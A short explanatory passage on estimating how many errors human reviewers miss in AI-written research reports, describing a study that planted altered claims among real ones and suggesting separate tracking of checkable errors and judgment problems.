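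Planting errors can work for the clearer kinds of error. *DeepFact* (2026) tested experts by hiding claims with known answers among the claims they were checking in AI-written research reports. The researchers altered real sentences to introduce errors such as a wrong citation, a faulty inference or an overly general conclusion, and checked every altered claim themselves. A quarter of the items were test claims, and four fifths of those were false. A team measuring its ordinary detection rate should plant far fewer errors, since this many could make reviewers unusually suspicious.

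The hypothetical team could therefore keep two records for its reports. The first would cover wrong figures, missing sources and misquotations. These have checkable answers, so the team can estimate how many it missed in the same way as for code. The second would cover overstated conclusions and poor judgment. A detection rate measured on planted wrong figures would not apply to these problems, so the team could have several people assess the same random sample and publish the range of their counts.
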